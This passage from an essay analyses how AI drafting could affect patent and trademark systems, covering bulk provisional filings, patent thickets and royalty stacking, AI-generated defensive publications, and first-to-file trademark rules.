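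Korean filings are easier to break down. Individuals filed 5,478 patent applications in January 2026, up from 1,766 a year earlier, which accounts for about half of the total rise. Small and medium-sized companies contributed another quarter. Part of the rise came from the Lunar New Year holiday, which fell in January in 2025 but in February in 2026, giving January 2026 about three extra working days. Adjusting for those days cuts the total rise from 45% to roughly 24%, though filings by individuals still more than doubled. Asia Business Daily reports that the growth among individuals is largely attributed to tools such as ChatGPT encouraging people to start one-person businesses. If so, AI is increasing the number of applicants, whether or not it also writes their applications. Trademark filings, which need almost no drafting, rose by 39.5% in the same month, which is consistent with a wave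 of new businesses.

### The United States and its backlog

*2025 U.S. Trends & Insights*, by IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data, reports that US applications fell by 9% in 2025, from a record of more than 430,000 to 393,344. The USPTO's own count of new filings rose by 2%, or about 9,000, in the year to September 2025. The two totals probably measure different things. IFI CLAIMS does not define its figure, but if it counts published applications, the fall mainly reflects filings from 2023 and early 2024 and is weak evidence of how applicants were using AI in 2025.

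Neither figure suggests a surge in applications. Summerfield guessed in December 2025 that the USPTO was probably receiving tens of thousands of low-quality AI-written applications. That could be true if most were provisional applications, which the office's count appears to leave out, or if they replaced applications that people would otherwise have written themselves. But the number of applications waiting for examiners has not visibly jumped.

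USPTO was already struggling with its normal workload. Its *2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026) records 576,103 unexamined applications in 2020 and an increase of almost 262,000 over the next four years. Part of that growth came before late 2022, when ChatGPT made AI drafting widely available, so the backlog is not good evidence of bulk filing by AI. In April 2026, USPTO (2026) announced that examiners were issuing more first decisions in a fiscal year than the office was receiving new applications, for the first time in nearly a decade.

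The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was less optimistic in November 2026. GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office* reports that the backlog fell from 838,000 in January 2025 to about 756,000 in August 2026. The USPTO wants to bring it below 599,000, but GAO thinks this is unlikely before 2031 unless fewer examiners leave. The share of examiners leaving rose from 2.9% in fiscal year 2020 to 7.6% in 2025, and was still 7.6% in August 2026. The average wait for a final decision had grown by 11% since January 2025, even as the backlog shrank.

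To get through the queue, the office has made examiners review more applications, cut their training and expanded its use of AI search tools. People GAO interviewed, including former officials and the examiners' union, warned that the heavier workload could drive more staff away. GAO also reports a risk to examination quality, which one would expect from Frakes and Wasserman's work on examiners with too little time.

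The USPTO has reduced its backlog by about 4,300 applications a month since January 2025. A surge the size of Japan's in December, 51,600 extra applications, would offset a year of that reduction. The applications would enter the backlog immediately, because the United States has no equivalent of Japan's three-year wait.

### The gene-fragment applications

Patent offices have dealt with machine-made claims before. In the early 1990s Craig Venter, a biologist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), used automated sequencing machines to read short fragments of human genes, called expressed sequence tags. The machines produced fragments much faster than anyone could work out what the genes did. NIH applied for patents on more than 300 fragments in June 1991 and more than 2,000 others in February 1992. It also tried to claim the full genes the fragments came from.

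NIH filed partly for defensive reasons. Its officials feared that publishing the fragments alone would make the full genes unpatentable, and that companies would then have no incentive to develop drugs from them. James Watson, who ran NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, attacked the plan because machines could read the fragments routinely. The USPTO rejected the patent claims in an initial decision in August 1992, and NIH dropped its applications in 1994 under a new director, Harold Varmus.

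Companies kept filing, in larger numbers. In 1996 the USPTO said it would normally examine no more than ten sequences per application, which made it more expensive to claim thousands. But the office did not exclude gene fragments, and in 1998 it granted a patent on some of them to Incyte, a Californian company.

In January 2001, new USPTO guidelines set a more general barrier by requiring every invention to have a "specific, substantial, and credible" use. A use is specific if it applies to the particular invention in the application rather than to everything of its kind. It is substantial if it has some real-world value, which rules out uses such as landfill for a complicated invention. It is credible if someone skilled in the field would believe it.

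The federal appeals court for patent cases applied this standard in *In re Fisher* (2005). Monsanto, an agricultural company, wanted to patent five fragments of maize genes and listed seven uses for them, such as mapping the maize genome and measuring how active the genes were. The majority ruled against Monsanto, reasoning that any fragment of a maize gene could be used in these ways. Because Monsanto did not know what the underlying genes did, the majority considered the fragments only a starting point for more research. One judge dissented, arguing that a research tool such as a microscope is useful even when it takes scientists just one step closer to an answer.

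The rule was efficient because it let examiners reject a fragment of unknown function without first searching the prior art for it. But 14 years passed between NIH's first application and the court's decision. The rule would also be a weaker defence against applications written by language models. Sequencing machines produce only a string of letters, whereas a language model can write a specific and believable use for almost any device it describes. Its applications are more likely to fail on other grounds, either because they don't explain how to make the device work or because no person really invented it.

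### Who would flood a patent office, and what would stop them

Villasenor suggests that someone might pay to file hundreds of AI-written provisional applications because a full application can rely on several provisionals at once. A claimant who files 500 provisionals on one day can spend the following year deciding which to combine. There are about 250 billion billion ways to choose ten of them. Nearly all the combinations would be nonsense, but a few might fit the way the market has moved by then.

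Villasenor described several ways to make money from bulk provisional applications. The quickest is to sell them immediately, warning each potential buyer that a competitor might buy them instead. The seller has the advantage at first, because the buyer needs several months to prepare full applications. Later the buyer can hold out for a lower price, because any unsold provisionals become worthless after twelve months. A more patient seller could pick out the best material, write full applications and charge more for them, especially if the descriptions left room for continuations. The claimant could also obtain patents and earn money from licences and lawsuits. Villasenor thought the total cost would be too high for most individuals but well within the means of large companies and hedge funds.

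All these plans depend on a person having thought of the invention. US law calls this conception, which courts define as a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention in the inventor's mind. Someone who files 500 AI-written provisionals and returns eleven months later to combine ten of them had no such idea when filing. Villasenor argues that the later application should lose its early priority date. But an examiner normally has to check whether the provisionals support the later application only if a conflicting document appeared between the two filing dates, so a bad priority claim can easily go unnoticed.

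The cost of arguing with examiners would also hold a bulk filer back. In a 2021 survey that Villasenor cites, the median charge for amending an application and answering an examiner's objections ranged from $2,000 to $3,500. If each of a thousand applications needed two such responses at $3,000 each, the responses would cost $6 million, three times the cost of drafting and filing the applications with AI. In 2024, Villasenor expected that this work would still take a lot of attorney time. AI agents have become much better at long tasks since then, so this obstacle has probably shrunk, although someone must still take responsibility for the filings.

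The risks grow if the owner tries to enforce a patent. The other side can question the named inventor under oath, and a person named on hundreds of applications filed the same day would struggle to explain how each idea arose. If the inventor had never read or understood the application, a court might find serious misconduct and refuse to enforce the patent. That finding can extend to related patents, so one inventor's testimony could make much of a portfolio unenforceable. These risks have little effect on a pending application, so a claimant who only wants to unsettle competitors for a few years may never have to produce an inventor.

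Villasenor notes that a careful claimant could ensure its inventors understand every application before filing, and could spread the applications among many people. But this brings back the human labour that AI was supposed to remove. If reading and understanding one application takes two hours, a thousand would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of one person's full-time work.

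## How overlapping patents block other people

A granted patent doesn't give its owner permission to use the invention, which may depend on something somebody else has patented. If one company owns a patent on a phone battery and another owns a patent on the circuit that charges it, neither can sell a phone with both parts until it gets a licence from the other. A patent thicket is a set of overlapping patents, all of which a maker must license to sell one product.

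### How a thicket forms

Patent thickets usually form without anyone planning them. In *Navigating the Patent Thicket* (2001), the economist Carl Shapiro compared technology to a pyramid in which each inventor adds a block on top of earlier ones. If enough blocks are patented, the next builder needs permission from everyone who laid a block underneath, and each may charge for it. The United States granted nearly 5,000 patents on microprocessors in 1998 alone, so a chip designer could easily infringe one without knowing it.

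The maker of a product covered by several patents needs a licence from every holder, because any one of them can sue even if all the others have granted licences. But if two patents cover alternative ways of doing the same job, the maker needs only one of them and can choose the cheaper. A field can therefore have thousands of patents with very little blocking if many of them cover alternatives.

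### How royalties add up

In 1838 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot studied makers of brass, who had to buy copper from one monopolist and zinc from another. He showed that brass would cost more than if a single firm sold both metals, and that the two monopolists would earn less. Each monopolist kept the whole gain from raising its own price, while the fall in brass sales hurt both. The same thing happens when several patent holders each charge a royalty on one product, a problem economists call royalty stacking.

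A small model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose consumers buy Q = 1 − P units of a product at price P. They buy 1 unit (say, ten million phones) when the price is zero and none when the price is 1 (say, $100). Each of N holders owns a patent that every maker needs, and sets its own royalty, r, on each unit sold. The makers have no other costs and compete so hard that the price equals the total royalty, R.

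A holder's income is r × (1 − R). If it raises its royalty slightly, it gains that amount on each of the 1 − R units still sold. But sales fall by the same slight amount, and the holder loses r on each lost sale. Its income is highest when the gain and the loss cancel out, at r = 1 − R. Every holder makes the same calculation, so R = N × r. Substituting this gives r = 1 − N × r, and therefore:

- each royalty is 1/(N + 1)
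- the total royalty, and so the price, is N/(N + 1)
- output is 1/(N + 1)
- each holder earns 1/(N + 1)²

| Independent holders | Total royalty | Output | Income of each holder | Income of all holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.111 | 0.222 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.090 |

Patents do more damage when many owners hold them than when one does, even though none of the many owners gains from it. A single owner of all the patents cuts sales to half of what they would be if the inventions were free to use. Nine separate owners cut sales to a tenth of the free-use level, and together earn only about a third as much as the single owner would.

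Each new holder also earns less than the one before, which limits the gain from joining a thicket. In the phone example above, a sole holder earns $250 million, the tenth to join earns about $8.3 million and the hundredth about $98,000. In a big market, joining would still be worthwhile for the tenth holder, but legal costs could easily use up the hundredth holder's share.

In the formulas, the royalty depends on the number of owners, not the number of patents. An owner with a thousand essential patents can charge no more than an owner with one, so bulk filing for a single owner does not raise the royalty, but splitting the patents between separate companies might. If one of nine holders divides its patents between two companies that really set their royalties independently, the two together earn 0.0165 instead of 0.0100, and the other eight holders earn less.

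The result depends on the assumptions. *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (Lemley and Shapiro, 2007) models a single maker with no close competitors, which adds its own profit margin. This halves output again, to 5% with nine holders. Shapiro's 2001 article gives a different rule, that N holders raise the markup to N times the monopoly level, but this holds only for some patterns of demand. In the model here, nine holders raise the price from 0.5 to 0.9. The model also assumes that every patent is valid and that makers cannot design around any of them. In practice, royalties stop rising when redesigning the product becomes cheaper than paying them.

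### Charging after the maker has committed

A patent owner can often charge more by waiting until a maker has committed to a design, which economists call hold-up. Suppose a maker can choose between two designs, and the patented one would bring in $1 million more. Before production starts, the maker would pay at most $1 million for a licence. Once its factory is running, switching designs would cost $2 million in redesign and $20 million in lost sales. The maker would now pay up to $23 million, although the invention is no more useful.

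The patent holder can back such a demand by threatening to seek an injunction, a court order to stop selling the product. Lemley and Shapiro's main example is the BlackBerry, an early mobile email device. Its maker paid $612.5 million to settle a patent case in 2006, about 18 times what a jury had awarded. The settlement also covered future use, but Lemley and Shapiro think ordinary royalties for those years would have come to much less.

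Finding the patent early doesn't always help. A maker that designs around a doubtful patent gives up the feature for certain, even though a court might have found the patent invalid. So it would pay as much to keep the feature as it would if the patent were sure to be valid. If the patent has a one-in-three chance of holding up in court, that payment is three times what Lemley and Shapiro consider a fair royalty.

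Apple, Intel, Microsoft and three other technology companies paid for this research, and companies like these would gain from lower royalties. The Harvard law professor Einer Elhauge argued in *Do Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking Lead to Systematically Excessive Royalties?* (2008) that hold-up models overstate royalties by assuming constant demand, a single round of bargaining and equally well-informed parties. He also thought that the royalties these models predict are often below the optimal level.

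In the United States, hold-up became harder in 2006. Until then, the federal appeals court for patent cases ordered an injunction almost automatically once a patent owner had won. The Supreme Court rejected this rule in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a dispute over a patent on online marketplaces. According to the opinion in WIPO's collection of judgments, the owner must show that it has suffered irreparable harm, that money would not make up for it, and that an injunction is fair given the hardship to each side and would not harm the public interest. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for himself and three other justices, added that money may be enough when the patent covers a small component of a product and the owner uses the threat of an injunction for "undue leverage in negotiations."

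The Court also refused to rule out injunctions for owners that only license their patents. But in the following years, US courts regularly denied injunctions to owners that neither made products nor competed with the infringer. A bulk filer that makes nothing could therefore collect money from a product's maker but would struggle to get the product taken off the market. A company that sells a competing product has a better chance of an injunction, but its rivals can sue it in return.

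### Why an untested patent has value

Courts rarely decide whether a patent is valid. In *Probabilistic Patents*, Lemley and Shapiro (2005) reported that only 0.1% of patents go to trial, and that courts invalidate nearly half of those that are fully litigated. They described a patent as a right to try to exclude others, not a guarantee of exclusion.

The right to sue over a patent can be worth money even when the patent would probably fail in court. For example, suppose a patent owner sues a manufacturer for infringement. The patent has a 25% chance of being upheld, damages would be $4 million if it is, and a trial would cost each side $1 million. At trial, the manufacturer would expect to lose $2 million and the owner would expect to break even, so both are better off if they settle for $1 million beforehand.

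With a 10% chance of success, the owner would expect to lose $600,000 at trial, so the maker can safely ignore the threat. Bulk filing can make the threat credible again. If the owner sues over ten such patents at once, the chance that at least one survives is 65%. Even if the bigger case costs each side $2 million, the owner now expects to gain about $600,000. This assumes that the patents fail independently. Patents that one AI model wrote from similar descriptions would probably share many flaws, which would lower the 65%.

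The maker may also be risking far more than $4 million. In a case Lemley and Shapiro cite, the biotechnology company Chiron sought over $1 billion from its competitor Genentech before a jury found Chiron's patent invalid in 2002. A maker that gets a patent invalidated pays the legal bill, but all its competitors can then use the invention too, so each maker has a reason to wait for another to fight the patent.

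A thicket of only weak patents may be worse than one that includes some strong ones. *Royalty Stacking and Validity Challenges* (Llobet and Padilla, 2022) showed that a maker has more reason to challenge a weak patent when the total royalties it pays are low. Owners of strong patents therefore have a reason to keep their royalties down, which forces owners of weak patents to charge less to avoid a lawsuit. There is less of this restraint when all the patents are weak, as they might be if AI wrote them with little human review.

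### Cross-licences and patent pools

Two manufacturers that could block each other usually sign a cross-licence, which lets each use the other's patents. Shapiro, who worked for Intel on such matters, reported that Intel and IBM had licensed most of their patents to each other, and that chip companies often included patents they would obtain in the next several years. Many of these deals had no per-unit royalty, only an initial payment from the company with the weaker patent portfolio.

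Cross-licensing gives companies a reason to build up patents to trade. Lemley and Shapiro's 2007 article cites research by Rosemarie Ziedonis, who found that semiconductor companies patented more aggressively when many outsiders held patents that complemented their own. AI makes patents cheaper to draft, so manufacturers might file in bulk just to protect themselves, and their filings would then get in the way of companies with no patents to trade.

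In a patent pool, several holders license their patents together for a single fee. The American aircraft industry formed one in 1917 to allow wartime production, after pressure from Franklin D. Roosevelt, then Assistant Secretary of the Navy. The nine holders in the pool for MPEG-2, a video compression standard, were eight companies and Columbia University. In the royalty model above, a pool of nine cuts the price from 0.9 to 0.5 and increases sales fivefold. Each member's income rises from 0.010 to 0.028, so consumers and patent holders both gain.

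However, a holder can earn even more by letting the others form a pool without it. If eight holders pool their patents and the ninth stays out, the pool and the outsider each set a royalty, and each collects 0.111. The outsider keeps its full share, four times what it would earn in a complete pool, while the eight members split theirs and get 0.014 each. Lemley and Shapiro cite a study of nine pools, some of which were missing as many as half to two thirds of the eligible holders. An owner that makes no products is especially hard to recruit, because it needs nobody else's patents.

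Patent pools can also harm competition if they include patents on competing technologies, since manufacturers could otherwise have licensed only the cheaper one. To guard against this, US regulators approved the MPEG-2 pool on the basis that an independent expert would check that each patent was essential to the standard. Such checks also make it hard to get a share of the royalties by submitting thousands of marginal patents.

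### What researchers have measured

Researchers can find patent thickets by looking for companies that block each other. *How to measure patent thickets*, by von Graevenitz, Wagner and Harhoff, does this with search reports from the European Patent Office, in which examiners mark earlier documents that stand in the way of a new application. The paper counts "triples", groups of three companies in which each has patents that block applications from the other two. Two companies can settle a conflict between themselves, but in a triple each deal depends on what the third company does. In filings from 1980 to 2003, triples became steadily more common in complex technologies, whose products combine many inventions, and stayed about as common in simpler ones.

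Triples show where patents overlap, but not whether the overlap stops anyone. Galasso and Schankerman tested this in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation* (2015), using 1,357 rulings on patent validity by the US appeals court for patent cases. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and individual judges voted against patents between 24% and 76% of the time. Some patents were therefore invalidated because of which judges heard the case. Later inventors must still cite an invalid patent as prior art, so a jump in citations after a ruling suggests that more people are building on the invention.

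The court invalidated 39% of the patents, and invalidation raised later citations to a patent by about 50% on average. The increase began only after two years, which suggests that it came from new projects rather than publicity about the case. Invalidation had no effect on citations to patents more than 15 years old, which had little time left to block anyone. The increase came entirely from patents owned by large companies, and small companies did most of the additional work that built on them.

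The table sets the two measurements side by side. The fields match only roughly, because the studies sort patents differently.

| Field | Average number of triples | Rise in citations after invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications | 78 in telecommunications, 48 in information technology | 178% |
| Electronics | 53 in semiconductors | 203% |
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | 3 in medical technology, 0 in biotechnology | 320% |
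| Drugs | 3 | No clear effect |
| Chemicals | 6 in organic fine chemistry | No clear effect |

Electronics and computing have many triples and a strong response to invalidation, though the electronics result disappears when Galasso and Schankerman analyse that field alone. Medical instruments and biotechnology have almost no triples but the strongest response. A likely reason is that a small company with no patents can't be part of a triple, however badly a large owner blocks it. An AI agent's patents could go uncounted in the same way if they blocked many companies but nobody's patents blocked the agent's own applications.

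Only about one US patent in 2,000 reached the appeals court, and those that did were unusually valuable. Even among these, invalidating a patent had no detectable effect in most cases. A random AI-written patent would probably block other people much less than these did.

Academic scientists seem to have little trouble with patents. Wesley Cohen and Walsh helped run a survey, published in 2005, of 414 biomedical researchers in universities, government and non-profit institutions. Of the 381 who answered questions about patents, only 32 believed they had used someone else's patented knowledge in the previous two years. Of those 32, four had changed their approach, five had delayed an experiment by more than a month, and none had abandoned a project. Among another 93 scientists, who studied three heavily patented proteins, 3% had stopped a project because of a patent. Refusals to share materials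 such as cell samples caused more trouble, and 19% of the main group could not get the last material they asked for.

But only 5% of the scientists regularly checked for patents. University laboratories can ignore patents because owners seldom sue over research that earns no money. A company selling a product is easier to find and has more to lose. Galasso and Schankerman also cite two studies in which patents or similar rights reduced follow-on biomedical research by roughly 20% to 40%. A survey can miss this reduction because scientists may not know that a patent led somebody else to choose a different topic.

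Some scholars doubt that thickets do much harm in any industry. *Debunking the Royalty Stacking Theory* (Hartline and Barblan, 2016) argues that there is no evidence of damage to competition. *Has the Academy Led Patent Law Astray?* (Barnett, 2017) points to the strong output of technology markets. Their argument counts against the simple royalty model, which predicts that a product with hundreds of independent patent holders would hardly sell at all, yet billions of people own smartphones. Companies evidently avoid most royalty stacking by cross-licensing, pooling patents or simply ignoring them. But an industry can grow quickly and still lose some of its small companies, and the court rulings suggest that these are the companies being blocked.

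### What a machine-made thicket would need

All these measurements come from patents that people wrote, but they suggest that AI-written patents could block someone only if they covered things that makers can't easily avoid. An agent would therefore do better to file patents on technology used in a technical standard, such as the rules that let phones connect to a network, than to file at random. Once companies have adopted a standard, they can't design around it without losing compatibility. Standards bodies usually make their members promise to license essential patents on reasonable terms, but this promise doesn't bind outsiders. An agent could also use continuations to aim new patent claims at a competitor's product after it launches.

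The owner would also need enough money to sue and inventors who could testify about their work. Its best targets would be small companies making complex products, because they have few patents to trade and cannot afford many lawsuits. A large manufacturer could fight back, buy the patents or redesign its product, and AI may make redesign cheaper too.

Whether patents block a product can depend more on what they cover than on how many there are. A typical drug depends on only a few patents, so a thousand more on loosely related chemistry might not affect it. But three or four patents on a video standard could be enough to stop a start-up from selling a networked camera that uses the standard, especially if different owners held them and each demanded a royalty without regard to the others.

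## Publishing inventions so that no one can patent them

Anyone can prevent a later patent on an invention by describing it in public first, because patent offices grant patents only for new inventions. Companies call this defensive publication when they do it deliberately. AI can now write the descriptions in bulk, so people have begun to use it against bulk patent filing.

### How defensive publication works

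Suppose a company invents a better valve but doesn't think a patent is worth the fees. It writes a description that another engineer could follow to build the valve, and adds variations that a competitor might try to patent instead. It must publish this before any competitor's priority date. US law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after their own publication, but the European Patent Convention has no general grace period, so publishing first usually rules out a European patent.

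The company also needs an outlet that examiners search. IBM had its own journal, the Technical Disclosure Bulletin, which published about 150,000 disclosures between 1958 and 1998, according to an essay on Live in the Future, a website that publishes inventions for the same purpose. The Bulletin then became part of Research Disclosure, a monthly publication founded in 1960. Anyone can pay to publish in it, anonymously or by name, and the publisher sends each issue to patent offices around the world. Since 2001, Research Disclosure has been on the list of literature that offices must check under the international patent treaty.

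Companies use this method for more than their minor ideas. In *Looking for Innovation Beyond the Patent System*, Ganglmair and Kann (2025) used a language model to compare patents with research disclosures from 1962 to 2022. Many of the disclosures came out before the most similar patents were filed. Ganglmair and Kann also cite a study based on 56 interviews with German industrial firms, in which seven out of ten companies used defensive publication for up to a third of their inventions.

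TDCommons is a free alternative that Google owns and funds. About 150 organisations, including HP, Cisco and Visa, had posted inventions there by February 2024, according to Slashdot's *This Tiny Website Is Google's First Line of Defense*, which quotes a WIRED article.

An examiner can easily miss a public document. *AI Prior Art Search* (Genin, Gorbunov and colleagues, 2025) describes prior art search as the most labour-intensive part of examination, and notes that even experienced searchers risk missing relevant documents because there are so many. The law firm Perkins Coie suggests publishing through a database that the USPTO licenses and searches. It also recommends making sure that search engines index the text, and posting translations for examiners in China, Japan and Korea.

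Some companies may prefer that competitors don't find their disclosures. *Publishing Disclosures to the Prior Art Database (PAD)*, a guide from the commercial service IP.com, explains its print-only option. The disclosure appears in a printed journal without the author's name and never goes online. If a court accepts that the journal was accessible to the public, the company can use the disclosure to attack a patent years later, even though few competitors will have read it.

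### Disclosures written by machines

In 2016 the artist Alexander Reben launched All Prior Art, which aims to publish "all possible new prior art" by algorithm. Its software joins phrases from US patents and published applications into new descriptions. Nutter's *Computer Generated Prior Art* puts the output at about 36,000 ideas a minute, most of them gibberish. By March 2022 the project had published more than 570 million ideas (Schneider, *Procedurally Generated Prior Art*, 2022), which would take about eleven days to generate at Nutter's rate.

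One disclosure that Schneider reproduces starts with a wearable device with a battery in its strap, then moves on to computer memory and a chemical for controlling soil pests. Reben expected most of the output to be nonsense, but thought that publishing millions of ideas at almost no cost would make it more likely that some counted as prior art. As of March 2022, no federal court opinion on prior art had cited the project.

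All the Patents has a similar plan to publish every possible combination of existing patent claims. Ten million claims would produce about 50 trillion pairs, and far more combinations of three.

Other recent projects publish far fewer inventions but describe each one in more detail. Archivist_Vale described one of them, Unpatentable.org, in a December 2025 post, *I built an automated AI lab that generates and publishes inventions*. Some of its AI agents look for important problems. Others search patents and papers for gaps and propose solutions, and a final group writes three reports on each invention, totalling more than 120 pages. By then the site had published 900 inventions and was adding about four a day. The agents choose the inventions, but a person set their goal, and nobody gets exclusive rights.

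Live in the Future's *Defensive Prior Art* listed 237 disclosures on 28 November 2026, or about one a day since the first ones appeared on 31 March. They cover subjects such as kettles, furnaces and boat pumps. The site doesn't say whether AI wrote them, but in April Live in the Future explained how to set up an AI agent to publish a new disclosure every day "on autopilot". It also assured readers then that every technical claim on the site was specific enough to be prior art. By November it had replaced this with a warning that whether a disclosure counts as prior art depends on the facts of each case.

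Neither Archivist_Vale nor Live in the Future reports that an examiner or court has relied on any of these disclosures.

### What makes a disclosure count

In the United States, an online text counts as a "printed publication" if people with ordinary skill in the field could find it with reasonable effort. The federal appeals court for patent cases applied this test in *Blue Calypso v. Groupon* (2016). Groupon wanted to invalidate several patents using a report that a graduate student had posted on a web page. As Villasenor explains, the company could have shown either that a search engine had indexed the report or that the page was a prominent forum for the subject. It showed neither, so the report didn't count as prior art.

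To show that an invention is not new, a single document must describe every element of the patent claim. If an element is missing, the examiner can still combine the document with others and argue that the invention would have been obvious to a skilled person.

A document used to show that an invention is not new must also be enabling, meaning that a skilled person could make the invention by following it. Examiners presume that a document is enabling unless the applicant shows otherwise, according to the USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Even a description of a device that doesn't work can help show that an invention was obvious.

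Suppose an inventor applies to patent a kettle that detects limescale. It records the sound of each boil, times how long the water takes to heat, compares both with readings from when the kettle was clean, and alerts the owner when it needs descaling. Two years earlier, an AI agent published a four-page description of the same kettle, including where to put the microphone, how to correct for the amount of water, and how big a change should trigger the alert. Anyone who searches for "kettle limescale sensor" can find it. This disclosure should defeat the patent, even if nobody has ever built the kettle.

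Suppose the only earlier text came from a program that shuffles phrases from patents. The text mentions a kettle with a microphone, a memory that stores a time, and a warning light on a tractor. It does not describe comparing a boil with earlier readings, so it cannot show that the invention lacks novelty. A search for limescale wouldn't find it. An examiner could try to combine it with other documents, but it gives an engineer no reason to listen for limescale.

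Even the detailed disclosure would not block every patent on such a kettle. An inventor who found a new way to filter out kitchen noise could still patent that improvement. Archivist_Vale accepts that some AI-generated inventions on Unpatentable.org will be too vague to stop a very narrow patent claim.

### Should mass disclosures count at all?

Villasenor argues that huge databases of machine-written disclosures should not count as printed publications if no human has understood what is in them. He compares them to a library in an earlier case that had indexed documents only by title and author, which the court did not consider meaningful indexing. A paragraph among millions is just as hard to find if the searcher has to know its exact wording. He also thinks such a database is not a prominent forum, because a forum becomes prominent when people in a field publish serious work there. More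 broadly, he argues that patent law measures inventions against what a skilled person would know, and nobody can be expected to know something that no human has understood.

He also considers several replies a publisher could make. In *Blue Calypso* the court noted that Groupon had no evidence that "any combination of search words" would have found the report. A publisher could argue that one successful search is therefore enough, however odd the terms, and could even publish a list of searches that lead to each disclosure. The publisher could also point out that the skilled person is a legal fiction, presumed to know all the relevant prior art, including documents that no real engineer has read.

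For applications with a priority date of 16 March 2013 or later, US law also counts anything "otherwise available to the public" as prior art. Villasenor doesn't think this phrase makes the databases prior art. If it covered everything online, a page that was up for only an hour could block a patent.

Schneider reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. He notes that the law requires a human inventor for a patent but not a human author for prior art, and thinks even All Prior Art's jumbled text meets the formal requirements. The disagreement matters most for projects like Unpatentable.org. Villasenor's points about searching and prominence work well against millions of scrambled paragraphs, but less well against a few hundred readable documents that a search engine has indexed. His requirement of human understanding could still exclude those documents, but it would be hard to enforce, since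 a publisher could pay someone to read each one before posting it.

Villasenor is also worried that a company could use mass publication to get patents for itself. It could have AI generate a huge database of inventions in one field and publish it, which would stop competitors from patenting those inventions. Under US law, the company would then have a year to search the database for the best ideas and apply for patents on them. In late 2023, a suitable cloud server cost about $460 a month, so this would be much cheaper than reserving the ideas with thousands of provisional applications. However, the plan would work only if the database counted as prior art, and the company would have to claim that its inventors had thought of ideas they had actually found later in the database. It would also usually lose the chance to patent the same inventions in Europe.

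### What patent offices have done

In April 2024, the USPTO asked the public whether prior art must have a human author, and whether people who submit AI-generated prior art should have to identify it. It asked how to treat texts that contain made-up information, and whether examiners should still presume that such texts are enabling. It also asked whether the volume of AI-generated material could become an undue barrier to patents or make relevant documents too hard to find. The office said it had not taken a position, and followed up with a public listening session, announced in *Impact of the Proliferation of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024).

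The treaty governing the European Patent Office defines prior art as everything made available to the public before the filing date, in writing, by speech, by use or in any other way. The definition does not mention who or what produced the information.

*AI as an Inventor of Patents* (Yabe, 2025) reports that an official Japanese subcommittee on the patent system has been considering which inventions examiners may cite as prior art. The Japan Patent Office's study of how to protect AI inventions, *AI発明の保護に関する調査研究報告書* (2026), found that none of the companies and experts consulted wanted to exclude material just because AI had generated it. JIPA, a Japanese industry association, also accepts that examiners can cite any public technical information, but would limit this where it is unclear whether the technology is feasible. That limit may be easier to apply than a rule about authorship, because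 an examiner can often judge from a text whether the device it describes would work, but not whether a person wrote the text.

### How well it works as a defence

Defensive publication is cheap compared with fighting a patent. If each AI-written disclosure costs $20, the same as the patent drafts priced earlier, a thousand would cost $20,000, less than half of the $51,875 in official fees for one full inter partes review.

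Publishing deters a bulk filer only if it lowers the chance of getting a patent enough to make filing unprofitable. Suppose an AI-drafted application normally has a 20% chance of success. At the full US fee, an application for a patent worth $50,000 breaks even at a 4.3% chance, so the disclosures would have to block nearly four out of five of the applications that would otherwise succeed. For a patent worth $15,000, the break-even chance is about 17.5%, so blocking one in eight would be enough. Publication could therefore discourage many barely profitable filings but do little to protect the most valuable inventions. A filer's AI agent could also read the disclosures and write applications that avoid them.

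A disclosure has no effect on a patent application with an earlier priority date. If an agent files in January and somebody publishes the same invention in March, the invention in the application still counts as new, and the publisher may not learn of the application for more than a year. The agent could also still add patent claims through continuations.

Defensive publication can't stop anyone from claiming trademarks, domain names or satellite frequencies, because those claims don't depend on novelty. A squatter could still register every name on a published list of a million unused domain names.

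Large numbers of disclosures can also make examination worse. If a search turns up 60 extra documents that look relevant, and each takes five minutes to rule out, the examiner loses five hours, more than a quarter of the 19 hours that a US application gets on average. AI search tools might reduce the loss, but an examiner would still have more documents to judge.

Honest inventors may suffer as well. An engineer could spend two years making a device work, only to lose the patent because of a machine-written description that nobody had read. Investors who expected this might not fund the work. NIH officials similarly feared that publishing gene fragments would discourage investment.

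Companies can also publish to stop a rival from getting a patent or to make it harder to get. Ganglmair and Kann cite the law professor Gideon Parchomovsky, who wrote about this tactic in 2000. Lichtman, Baker and Kraus examined it the same year in *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*. Suppose two companies are competing for a patent worth $10 million, and the leader has an 80% chance of getting it. If the other company publishes its partial results, the final step may look too obvious for either to patent. Each might then earn $3 million by selling the product in competition. The company that is behind gains by publishing, because its 20% chance of the patent was worth only $2 million.

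The public gains too, because it can buy the product from two competing companies. But if the research costs $5 million and the leader expects its rival to publish, the leader would lose $2 million by starting the project. AI could make this tactic more common, because a company that had fallen behind could publish hundreds of plausible next steps in its competitor's research without doing much research of its own.

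## Trademarks and domain names

Names are easier to claim than inventions because the claimant doesn't have to invent anything. People were claiming names in bulk long before AI could draft a patent application.

### First to use and first to file

In the United States, the business that first sells goods under a name generally has the better right to it, even if it hasn't registered it. In China and many other countries, the right usually goes to whoever files first. Suppose an Ohio bakery has sold bread as Millrise since 2022, and a speculator applies for the name in both countries in 2026. The bakery can defeat the US application by showing its earlier sales. In China, the speculator will probably get the trademark, and the bakery will have to buy it, prove bad faith, or wait three years and ask the trademark office to cancel it for lack of use.

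US applicants also have to show that they use the mark by sending the USPTO a specimen, usually a photograph of the name on a product or its label. A business that hasn't started selling can file if it genuinely intends to use the mark. Filing secures its priority date, but the USPTO normally doesn't register the mark until the business sends a specimen.

US trademark law requires genuine use of a name in the ordinary course of trade, and excludes use that merely reserves a right. An AI agent could try to meet this requirement by offering T-shirts under a thousand names through a print-on-demand service and waiting for somebody to buy one of each, but one sale per name would probably not be enough.

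### How much of the language is taken

In *Are We Running Out of Trademarks?*, Beebe and Fromer (2018) compared lists of common English words and surnames with US trademark records up to 2016 and with about 128 million .com domain names.

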